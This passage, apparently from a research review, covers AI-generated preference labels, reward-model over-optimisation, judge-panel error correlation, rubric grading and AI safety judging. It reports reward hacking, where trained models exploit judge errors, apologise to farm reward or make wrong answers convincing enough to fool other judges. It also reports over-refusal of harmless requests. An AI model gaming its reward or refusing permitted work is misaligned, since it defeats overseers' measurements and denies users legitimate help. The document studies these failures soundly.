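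Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove a bias toward length, because the longer answer is longer in either position. Developers have to correct for length separately, for example by matching lengths, as DeepSeek did. Matching doesn't remove a preference for confident phrasing or elaborate formatting in answers of equal length, and it can discard real information when the longer answer is better because it is more complete. Human labels have this problem too. The correlation of 0.16 in *Aligning to Illusions* came from a reward model trained on human labels.

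An AI judge may also favour its own text, or text from related models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, showed one way this can happen without any preference for a familiar style. They used each judge's answers to multiple-choice questions as the marking key for other models, so a judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake itself. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, and some markedly overrated models from their own provider. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong.

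Swapping the order of the answers or controlling for their length doesn't reduce this bias, because the mistake shared by the judge and the model that wrote the answer is still there. Using a judge from a different provider should reduce the part of the bias that comes from the two models being related. The benefit is limited, however, because models from different providers also share many mistakes.

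### Why optimisation makes systematic error worse

A reward model that overrates padding may do little harm while padding is rare, but selecting answers with high scores can make padded answers common. Suppose one answer in 100 is padded, and the reward model scores every padded answer above every other. An answer taken at random has a 1% chance of being padded. If the language model writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling), the chance is 63%. With 500 answers it is over 99%. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. An answer that the reward model underrates does less damage because it is less likely to be selected.

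The standard experiment on this is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring the effect with people would have taken a very large number of labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which smaller reward models learned. Gao and colleagues then optimised answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one. At first both scores rose. Beyond some point the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, which is known as over-optimisation. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

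best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are fitted constants. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after looking at samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the gold score fell more slowly.

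Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to the reward model's errors on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after the extra text has stopped helping. They had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. Random error alone does not explain the fall. If the reward model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, with a third of the true score's variance, the true score would rise by three quarters of any gain in the measured score, and would not fall.

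The labels in this experiment contained no errors by the experiment's own standard, because the gold model always chose the answer it scored higher. Over-optimisation can therefore happen without biased labels, and biased labels add to it. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out cases where the labels themselves miss what people want.

Fresh labels help with the first problem. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds and training a new reward model for each adds β × d × log k to the gold score. But if the developer uses the same AI judge every round and that judge favours padding, each new set of labels will reinforce the padding learned in the last round.

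Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Without the fitted constants, this trend implies that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the best score by only about 40%. The same trend held when they added random error that changed 33.6% of the labels.

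This is limited support for the claim that random error is tolerable. Aouad and colleagues made mistakes more likely on pairs of answers close in quality, where a wrong label matters least, and their proof assumes that labeling errors are independent. They also selected among answers a fixed model had already written, rather than training the model further.

Controlled experiments on checkable tasks compare the two kinds of error more directly. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) added errors to the program that checked a model's answers. Flipping rewards at random slowed training, but the model ended at a similar level. Consistently rejecting some correct answers, such as those written in English, had much the same effect. Consistently accepting some wrong answers, such as those containing a particular keyword, made performance stall or collapse, depending on the pattern. *Breaking the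 Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) likewise found that, at equal error rates, rewarding wrong answers did much more harm than failing to reward right ones. Errors that depended on the model being trained also did more harm than independent errors.

Preference labels can produce the same kind of failure. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The model in training apologised more and more to get those scores, until training collapsed. AI judges used directly as the reward are no safer. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning easily exploited language models judging mathematics, and that ordinary wrong solutions were enough.

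Some systematic errors are harmless because training cannot exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, cites faulty coding tests that inflated the reward during training without changing accuracy on new problems. It also reports a rough threshold from one set of experiments, in which judges with at most 81% accuracy made the model worse than when it started, while those with at least 92% improved it. But overall accuracy is only a coarse guide. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among the best answers is what matters under optimisation, because training selects those answers. An AI judge with a 10% error rate could therefore be safe or ruinous, depending on whether the model in training can easily find and reproduce the judge's errors.

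### What a panel of AI judges can repair

Asking several AI judges can correct for one judge's repeated mistakes to the extent that the judges' mistakes differ. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from guessing. Sharing a provider raised that figure by only about 2 percentage points. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

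Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula above, they were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel was right on 72% of the items in the main dataset, while independent judges of the same ability would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Letting the judges reason in writing first made their errors slightly more alike. On the RewardBench preference pairs, the panel was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time.

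Newer judges are more accurate but have even more of their errors in common. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 400 pairs from the second version of RewardBench, each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adjusting for the difficulty of each pair barely changed the correlation. On 300 pairs about safety, the three averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote was slightly worse, at 68%.

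| Panel, on the same 400 RewardBench pairs | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five open-weight ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

These figures from Hossain and colleagues show why independence isn't enough. Adding weak open-weight judges to strong ones introduced different errors but also more of them, and the larger, mixed panel did slightly worse on these pairs than the three frontier judges alone. On the safety pairs, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3%. Neither result would be obvious in advance, so a developer needs some pairs with trusted labels to find out which panel to use.

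More sophisticated ways of combining votes have not solved the problem. Kohli tried several, and the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with weights set using the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted examples to choose between majority voting and three alternatives, and their method chose majority voting on all eight new datasets.

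The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that panels of reward models reduce over-optimisation but do not eliminate it. It also cites evidence that a model trained against one judge can learn to make wrong answers more convincing, and that these answers can fool judges from other model families. A second AI judge added to check the first may therefore approve the same wrong answers. People might catch some of them, since their errors may differ from those of models, but Kohli leaves open whether panels that combine people and models would do better.

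## How AI labels are produced in bulk and how they compare with human labels

In the main head-to-head test, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023), models trained on AI labels did not turn out worse than models trained on human labels, even though AI judges repeat their own mistakes and share many of them with other judges. The paper also describes its labelling procedure in enough detail to follow a single label from start to finish.

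### Making one label

The judge was a general-purpose model with no special training for labelling. Its prompt began with instructions. For summaries, the short version was only a request to choose the better one, while the long version resembled the guidelines human labellers get and defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Some prompts then included worked examples. The prompt ended with the source text, the two answers, and a closing phrase such as "Preferred Response=", which the judge completed with "1" or "2".

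Lee and colleagues sometimes asked the judge to explain which answer was better, then added the explanation to the prompt before asking for the number.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescaled them to sum to one. Suppose a judge compares the two replies to the panicking presenter, with the warm reply first, and gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.15, with the rest going to other words. After rescaling, the warm reply gets 0.60 / 0.75, or 80%. The judge then compares the same pair in the opposite order, because position can affect its answer, and this time the warm reply gets 55%. The label is the average, 67.5% for the warm reply, which trains the reward model towards a score gap of 0.73.

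Some developers also discard near-ties. DeepSeek and NVIDIA both dropped pairs without a clear or consistent winner, but Lee and colleagues do not describe discarding near-ties. Graded labels make this less necessary. If the judge splits a pair 52 to 48, the label trains the reward model towards a gap of only 0.08 between the two answers' scores, so the model learns to rate them about equally. But if a developer reduces each label to a chosen and a rejected answer, as standard DPO requires, that pair counts as much as one the judge splits 95 to 5.

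The pipeline in *RightDiff* (2026) breaks the judgment into more steps. A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters contrasts the two answers, writes criteria for the prompt with the answers hidden, checks the answers against each criterion, and then picks a winner. The pipeline discards any judgment that contains a quotation not found in the answers or contradicts the dataset's existing label. The model therefore supplies the reasoning but cannot change the existing labels, some of which rest on human checks.

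Lee and colleagues found that elaborate prompts raised agreement with human labels only slightly. Their best prompts matched the human label on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harm pairs, one to three percentage points above the simplest prompt. Adding eight worked examples to the long instructions for summaries cut agreement from 77% to 70%. Sampling 16 explanations and averaging the resulting labels also lowered agreement, and more random sampling lowered it further.

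The judge's size mattered much more. On summaries, agreement fell from 78% with the largest PaLM 2 model to 74% with a smaller one and 63% with the smallest. Lambert likewise describes a capability threshold for supervising other models, which GPT-4 met but GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 were too unreliable to meet.

Human labellers agreed with one another on 73% to 77% of pairs in the same summary dataset, slightly below the judge's 78%. But Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the human labeller had expressed high confidence. Those pairs are presumably easier, so the comparison favours the judge.

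### The head-to-head test

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) means training on AI labels. Lee and colleagues compared it with RLHF on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and replying harmlessly. They had the largest PaLM 2 model relabel existing human-labelled pairs and trained one reward model on each set of labels. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the same small starting model, and people ranked the answers.

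Both kinds of training made the summaries longer, at about 160 characters compared with 132 for the starting model. People tend to favour longer answers, so the figures in brackets are estimates of the result if the answers had been equally long.

| Share of comparisons won | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI-labelled model against starting model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human-labelled model against starting model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
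| AI-labelled model against human-labelled model | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

Before the length adjustment, none of the differences between AI and human labels was statistically significant. On the third task, evaluators marked each reply as harmless or harmful. They found 88% of the AI-labelled model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labelled model and 64% for the starting model. This measure ignores whether a reply helps the user, so a model could raise its score by declining more requests.

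The human-labelled reward models were better at predicting human labels they had not seen. On summaries they got 79% right, against 74% for the AI-labelled model, and on helpfulness 76%, against 68%. One explanation is that the unseen labels came from the same labellers and guidelines as the training labels, so a reward model could learn the labellers' habits as well as what makes an answer good. Another result also suggests that matching human labels is a poor guide to a reward model's usefulness. For summaries, the reward model trained on labels made with the short instructions matched human labels better than the one from the long instructions, yet evaluators preferred the model trained with the long-instruction labels 59% of the time.

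Adding AI labels to the human labels for summaries did not improve results. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06, including showing the pair in both orders, and a human label cost $0.67, so equal quality was a strong argument for using AI labels.

The result is limited because the model being trained was the smallest version of PaLM 2 and the human labels came from general labellers, not specialists. On a fourth dataset, from Stanford, neither human nor AI labels led to a meaningful improvement once Lee and colleagues corrected for length. They also say that labels from carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law.

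*HRLAIF* (2024) found that training on AI labels made a model win more comparisons in human evaluation but lowered the share of answers that people found satisfactory. The paper attributes this to AI labels being less accurate on certain types of task, which left the reward model poor at judging correctness. People can prefer one answer to another even when both are wrong, so win rates like those in the table could hide this problem.

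### How much of the gain comes from a stronger teacher

A strong AI model can also write answers for a weaker model to imitate. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether this simpler method works as well as having the strong model label pairs of answers.

Many open models at the time were trained first to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then on preference labels from GPT-4, a stronger model. Sharma and colleagues applied this recipe to a range of pretrained models, using 10% of the prompts for imitation and 90% for labels. The GPT-4 labels improved every model, often by more than 10 percentage points on a benchmark of 805 instructions, although Llama 7B gained much less. But every model did at least as well when it was trained without labels, only to imitate GPT-4's answers on all the prompts. When GPT-4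 supplied both the answers to imitate and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

Their explanation is that a judge can only pick the best of what a model already writes. If a weak model almost never produces a good answer, the judge rarely has one to choose, whereas imitation trains the model on good answers directly. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, imitating a good but imperfect teacher worked better than training on perfectly accurate labels of a weak student's answers.

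GPT-4 also judged the finished models. Sharma and colleagues argue that this should have favoured the models trained on GPT-4's labels, since GPT-4 used the same prompt for labelling and judging. However, GPT-4 may also favour models that write like it, which would help the models trained to imitate it. The experiment had no human evaluators, so it can't separate the two effects.

The critique doesn't undermine Lee and colleagues' comparison of AI and human labels, because both models in that test had the same starting point. A stronger teacher also cannot explain two of their other results. When the judge was no larger than the model being trained, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the researchers replaced the reward model with a copy of the starting model, which scored each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement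 learning. People preferred the trained model's answers 66% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human labels, because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one. For an AI model, comparing may cost more than writing, since it has to read both answers. Imitation is also limited at the frontier, where, as Lambert notes, developers have no stronger model to learn from. They need labels that can improve a model beyond its best available teacher, and these experiments on small models do not show whether AI labels can do that.

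### What specialist human labels add

NVIDIA continued to pay for human labels after it had automated most of its other post-training data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 labelled pairs covering general chat, science, code and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people took part. Science labellers needed a relevant degree, code labellers needed work experience in software engineering, and all of them could search the internet but not use language models.

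Three to five people labelled each pair and wrote a short reason. NVIDIA kept the three labels that agreed most closely and removed the pair if even those were far apart. It left ties out of reward-model training. The remaining labels agree very well, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, but NVIDIA had already removed much of the disagreement, so this figure is a poor measure of how often specialists agree before filtering.

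Wang and colleagues argue that a dataset labelled by GPT-4 can be no better than GPT-4's judgment, which was correct on 86% of the RewardBench benchmark. They also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists despite having the strongest models. The hiring is indirect evidence at best, and they acknowledge that they know of no evidence on how AI models playing the role of specialists compare with human specialists.

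Reward models trained on parts of the new data reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of picking the better answer. The best earlier results were about ten points lower, but some of that gap came from a newer base model. When Wang and colleagues trained the same base model on an older dataset, also labelled entirely by humans, it reached 77.3% and 68.6%, so the data account for about five points. It scored a little lower when trained on either of two older datasets that mixed human and AI labels. The datasets also differed in their prompts and answers, so these results don't isolate the effect of who did the labelling.

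Specialist labels also had faults. The reward model trained on the English pairs picked the right answer 85% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 60% when the wrong answer was longer. A reward model trained only on the code labels scored 55% on JudgeBench's coding questions, close to guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest the score was low because JudgeBench measures only correctness, while they had asked labellers to consider comments and coding style too. If so, specialists are most useful in coding for judging a program's readability, and automatic tests can check whether it works.

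Scores on such tests also predicted little about how well a reward model would work in training. The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score, trained on the multilingual pairs, raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on the chat benchmark Arena Hard from 62.4 to 69.8. The one trained on the English pairs raised it to 87.0, and an older reward model with a much lower RM-Bench score raised it to 80.7.

Human labels also remain important for testing reward models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists where the labels in these tests come from, and several of the tests for chat and writing use human votes. A developer who trains only on AI labels may therefore still rely on people to find out whether those labels worked.

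### Grading against a rubric

A preference label records which answer is better without recording why. A rubric sets out the reasons in advance, and an AI judge checks each answer against them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such checks directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. In one version, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is

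score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One of their science prompts asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene. The table gives a shortened version of the rubric, with the weights they assigned to each category, and shows the grades for this answer: "Boric acid dissolves better in ethanol, because both are polar and benzene is not."

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Met? |
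|---|---|---|---|
| States that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Explains this by the polarity of the solvents | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Discusses the role of solubility products, a measure used mainly for ionic compounds | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Avoids treating boric acid as an ionic compound | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

The answer gets 2.9 of 3.6 possible points, a score of 0.81. Naming ethanol without giving a reason would score 0.53, and a blank answer would score 0.25 because it avoids the pitfall. A rubric writer therefore has to consider what a lazy answer would score as well as what a good one should contain.

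Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, though it makes the reason for a score harder to trace.

Researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Training with the best rubric method led to higher scores than training with a judge that rated answers without a rubric. The relative gains were up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical test marked against doctors' criteria, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The advantage was smaller over a judge that could see a reference answer. Using the same general criteria for every prompt worked less well than writing criteria for each one.

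GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the larger gain may reflect its grading biases. The smaller gain, on GPQA, is more trustworthy because those questions have fixed answers. The choice of weights seemed to matter little, since removing the category labels raised the HealthBench score only slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

Rubrics can also be useful where a program can check the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, which a check of the answer alone would miss. It also cites work in which combining automatic checks with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

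### Who should write the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues compared human-written and AI-written rubrics on medical prompts. A model trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8% on HealthBench. With AI-written rubrics, the score was 35.9% if the model writing them had a reference answer and 32.0% if it did not. Another of their comparisons reports 37.2% for what appears to be the same set-up as the 35.9% result, so the 1.1-point gap between human and AI rubrics is probably too small to interpret. The gap between AI rubrics written with and without a reference answer is larger, at 3.9 points. On this evidence, an AI model can turn expert knowledge into criteria about as well as people can, but it does worse when it has to supply the knowledge itself.

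*RubricRAG* (2026) later also found shortcomings in AI-written criteria. A model asked to write medical rubrics without examples missed many of the clinically grounded criteria in human ones. A few examples helped slightly, and retrieving human rubrics for similar questions helped more. The study measured how closely the rubrics resembled human ones, which is not quite the same as how well they work.

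*Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) gives a more specific reason for the gap, which is that the model did not know the teachers' intentions. In one set of school science answers, the exercise was meant to assess how many scientific questions a pupil asked and whether they varied, and the human rubric scored exactly that. The AI-written rubric scored depth of understanding and particular biological concepts, which are also sensible things to value but were not the purpose of the exercise. Replacing human rubrics with AI ones did not consistently preserve scoring accuracy.

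AI-written rubrics did better in *R2-Write* (2026), a study of creative writing and reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the criteria, and three other models scored answers against them. Three human experts reviewed the models' scores and reasoning for 100 cases and agreed with them 90% of the time. The experts saw the models' scores before giving their own judgments, which probably raised agreement.

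Rubrics written by people can also give too much weight to surface features. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) examined a 100-point rubric that three Korean language and literature students helped develop and then used to score 30 essays. Essays by language models scored an average of 18 points higher than those by school students. Two of the 16 criteria, spelling norms and suitable register, accounted for 45% of the gap, and every rater gave every AI essay full marks for spelling. A model trained to score well on that rubric would soon have nothing more to gain on spelling, but the total score alone would not show this.

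### Which tasks the evidence covers

The comparisons of AI and human preference labels mainly use short summaries and everyday conversation. The rubric experiments extend to medical and scientific questions, school answers, creative writing and reports. Gunjal and colleagues say they did not test tool use or agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps to reach a goal. HelpSteer3 covers code and many languages, but NVIDIA filtered out unsafe prompts, so its specialists' labels are not evidence about judging harmful requests. The only direct safety comparison here is Lee and colleagues' harmlessness result, which concerns one dataset and a small model.

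### From verdicts to standards

As AI judges take over comparing answers, people spend less time on individual verdicts and more on writing the standards that judges apply. A human preference label covers one pair of answers, whereas a written standard can be used repeatedly. In Gunjal and colleagues' training, each prompt's criteria applied to 16 sampled answers every time the prompt came up, and a principle in Anthropic's constitution could apply to any harmful prompt. People can also contribute indirectly, by writing the reference answers or sample rubrics from which an AI model drafts new criteria.

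This gives each human decision, including each mistake, more influence. A labeller who misjudges one pair adds one error among thousands, which may average out, but if an expert leaves an important criterion out of a rubric, the error is systematic because the judge will overlook that criterion in every answer to the prompt. Reading a rubric may not be enough to catch such mistakes, since a criterion can look reasonable and still reward the wrong answers. People therefore still need to judge some answers without the rubric and compare their verdicts with its scores.

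## Judging safety: overt harm, regulated advice and people in distress

Safety-critical cases, which the common summary assigns to people, involve several different labelling tasks. When a user asks for malware, the labeller mainly has to check whether the model wrote any. When a user asks about a medicine or a loan, the labeller has to know what a careful professional would have said and notice if the answer left it out. When a user may be about to harm themselves, the labeller has to judge how a reply would affect that person. On answers to overtly harmful requests, AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Their record on regulated advice is weaker, and even clinicians often disagree about which replies to people in distress are good.

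### What went wrong with human safety labels

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI make a detailed case for AI safety labels, starting with the failures of human ones. They describe an experiment in which annotators ranked replies to users who had raised self-harm. Some annotators favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues blame such choices on vague instructions, which leave annotators to rely on their own assumptions.

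In another case, the individual labels may all have been sound. OpenAI asked annotators to collect four answers to each safety-related prompt and rate them from 1 to 7. The resulting comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The annotators knew the policy and had labelled similar prompts for several months. Many of the prompts were harmless, so the right response was to help, but only a third of these harmless prompts came with an example of a bad refusal. The data ended up with three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model learned to score refusing almost as highly as helping, and the model trained on it refused every harmless prompt in OpenAI's test. The researchers repaired the data by adding a stock refusal to the low-ranked answers for every harmless prompt, then trained a second model.

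An AI judge with equally vague instructions could have made the hotline mistake too. But OpenAI could have corrected that judge by rewriting its instructions, without collecting new human labels, just as Anthropic could by rewriting its constitution.

### Turning a policy into yes-or-no questions

Rule-based rewards, a method proposed by Mu and colleagues, start from a written policy that defines which requests are unsafe and how the model should respond to each kind. Their example policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The three allowed responses were to comply, to refuse briefly with an apology or, for self-harm, to decline in a way that acknowledged the user's feelings.

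Language models are more accurate when they answer one narrow question about a response than when they grade it against a whole policy. The researchers therefore broke the policy into 21 propositions, each true or false of a response, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user's values or contains disallowed content. Rules then state which propositions should hold for each type of response. The ideal brief refusal contains only an apology and a statement that the model can't help. A refusal that lectures the user ranks lower, and a response with disallowed content ranks last.

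The researchers marked the propositions true or false by hand for 518 answers, and revised the AI judge's prompts until its verdicts came close to theirs. The largest judge matched 93.6% of the researchers' labels, and the three smaller ones matched 75%, 68% and 44%. The largest judge was right 99.6% of the time about threatening language. Even with the policy split into small propositions, it did worst, at 83%, on whether an answer was complete and accurate, which required knowledge of the subject.

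The judge's verdicts enter the reward directly:

total reward = ordinary reward model's score + sum of (weight × probability that the proposition is true)

To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each prompt. For a request the model should refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with disallowed content. They then fitted the weights to reduce this penalty for each pair:

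penalty = max(0, 1 − (total reward of the better answer − total reward of the worse answer))

Suppose the ordinary reward model scores a lecturing refusal 0.8 points above a polite one. The penalty reaches zero only when the rules score the polite refusal at least 1.8 points above the lecturing one. Each response type needs about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes.

This arrangement also avoids the problem that made OpenAI's first model refuse everything. If the model in training refuses a harmless request, the judge gives that refusal a lower reward, even if the earlier data contained few bad refusals. A fixed list of rules misses cases unless it is long, and then many of its rules don't apply to a given prompt. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) proposes choosing the five most critical rules for each comparison.

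### Fewer needless refusals, slightly more unsafe answers

For the main test, researchers on the team judged answers from three models without knowing which model had written them. All three had trained on the same helpfulness data.

| Safety training | Answers free of unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
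| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, and it was higher with rule-based rewards. The model trained on human labels had become too cautious. In one published example, it refused to discuss the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

The human-labelled model was also the safest of the three. On unsafe prompts from real chatbot users, an automatic check found 99.8% of its answers free of unsafe content, compared with 96.0% for rule-based rewards and 69.3% for the model with no safety training. The combined score counts unsafe answers and needless refusals equally, so the human-labelled model ranks below the one with no safety training. On the rates in the table, a developer who considers one unsafe answer worse than five needless refusals would still choose the human labels.

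The experiment also changed how the labels were used, as well as their source. The human ratings trained a reward model, while the AI judged each new answer directly. The two sources worked well together. Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels reduced needless refusals by 16 percentage points in a medium-sized model.

The 2024 policy describes an older idea of a good answer. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, GPT-5 was trained with a newer method called safe completions, which teaches the model to help as far as it safely can, for instance with a partial or general answer. Judging whether a partial answer about a dangerous subject is general enough probably takes more expertise, from a person or an AI judge, than detecting an apology, which is easy.

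### How closely AI judges match people on harmful requests

Newer AI judges are good at telling whether a model helped with something it shouldn't have. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested 16 models on requests for help with research misconduct, such as fabricating data or steering a peer review away from a paper's flaws. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each answer complied or refused, and three people independently judged a sample of 1,000. Corrected for chance, agreement with the human consensus was 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and 0.87 for Claude, while agreement between pairs of human annotators ranged from 0.85 to 0.89.

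The benchmark had already sorted requests into misconduct and legitimate work, so the judges apparently only had to decide whether an answer helped with the request. Recognising misconduct is harder, at least for models answering the user. The 16 models refused 79% of the most overt requests but only 28% of the most disguised. A developer labelling unsorted conversations would need a judge that can also recognise disguised misconduct.

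*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar match on a broader set of harms. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3 scored material from 1 to 5 on each of twenty principles, including physical harm, privacy and child safety, and three people did the same for a sample of 80. For final answers, chance-corrected agreement on what was seriously unsafe averaged 0.74 between a model and a person, and 0.68 between two people. These figures pool all twenty principles, and most answers are unrelated to most of them, so some of the agreement probably comes from easy decisions, such as that instructions for a weapon do not infringe copyright. A model can also agree with people more than they agree with each other simply because it makes fewer random errors.

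### Six judges, six languages

Regulated advice is harder to label because a harmful answer may look ordinary. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six LLM judges on both regulated advice and overt harm. One set of 300 questions asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. A smaller set of 56 covered overt harms such as violence and crime. GPT-4o mini answered all of them in English, and Google Translate put each question and answer into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. The translations were meant to preserve the content, so a consistent judge should reach the same verdict in every language.

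The table shows how consistently each judge answered the question of whether the response was safe. Krippendorff's alpha is the chance-corrected figure.

| Judge | Regulated advice: raw agreement | Regulated advice: alpha | Overt harm: raw agreement | Overt harm: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 | 93.8% | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 0.51 | 97.4% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 | 94.7% | 0.80 |
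| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% | 0.29 | 95.5% | 0.75 |
| Command A | 98.7% | 0.09 | 94.6% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | Undefined | 84.6% | 0.50 |

Every judge with an alpha for both categories was more consistent on overt harm than on regulated advice. Raw agreement is misleading on regulated advice, where Claude Haiku has the lowest raw agreement but the highest alpha. GPT-4o mini, which was judging its own answers, gave the same verdict every time, so its alpha could not be calculated.

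Command A's 98.7% agreement across languages is weak evidence that its verdicts are consistent. Its agreement and alpha together imply that it gave one of the two verdicts, presumably "unsafe", only about 0.7% of the time (roughly 13 of 1,800 occasions). A judge that gave verdicts at random in those proportions would agree with itself 98.5% of the time, so nearly all of the agreement comes from how rarely Command A flags anything. When it flagged an answer in one language, it flagged the same answer in another only about one time in ten. The alpha is imprecise because it rests on so few flags, and the many answers that Command A passed may have been safe, but a developer could not rely on its flags to find the unsafe ones.

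The judges also disagreed with one another, partly because they applied different standards. On the English regulated-advice answers, alpha across the six judges was −0.04, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.60 on overt harm. Claude Haiku labeled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all, while the other judges accepted more of it. The judges had to decide whether each response was safe, but the prompt included no rule on whether a model should give such advice. In *Chain of Risk*, where each score came with a written description and examples, the same Claude model was one of the two judges that agreed well with people.

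Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their study measures consistency and cannot show which judge was right. Most of the judges were small models, and larger ones may be more consistent. The study may also exaggerate the contrast between the two sets of questions, because GPT-4o mini mostly refused the overtly harmful requests, and a refusal is easy to recognise as safe in any language.

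In the sample of individual verdicts they read, Gemini seemed better at noticing what an answer contained than what it omitted. For example, it called a Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings but passed the English original, which lacked them too.

### Medical answers when information is missing

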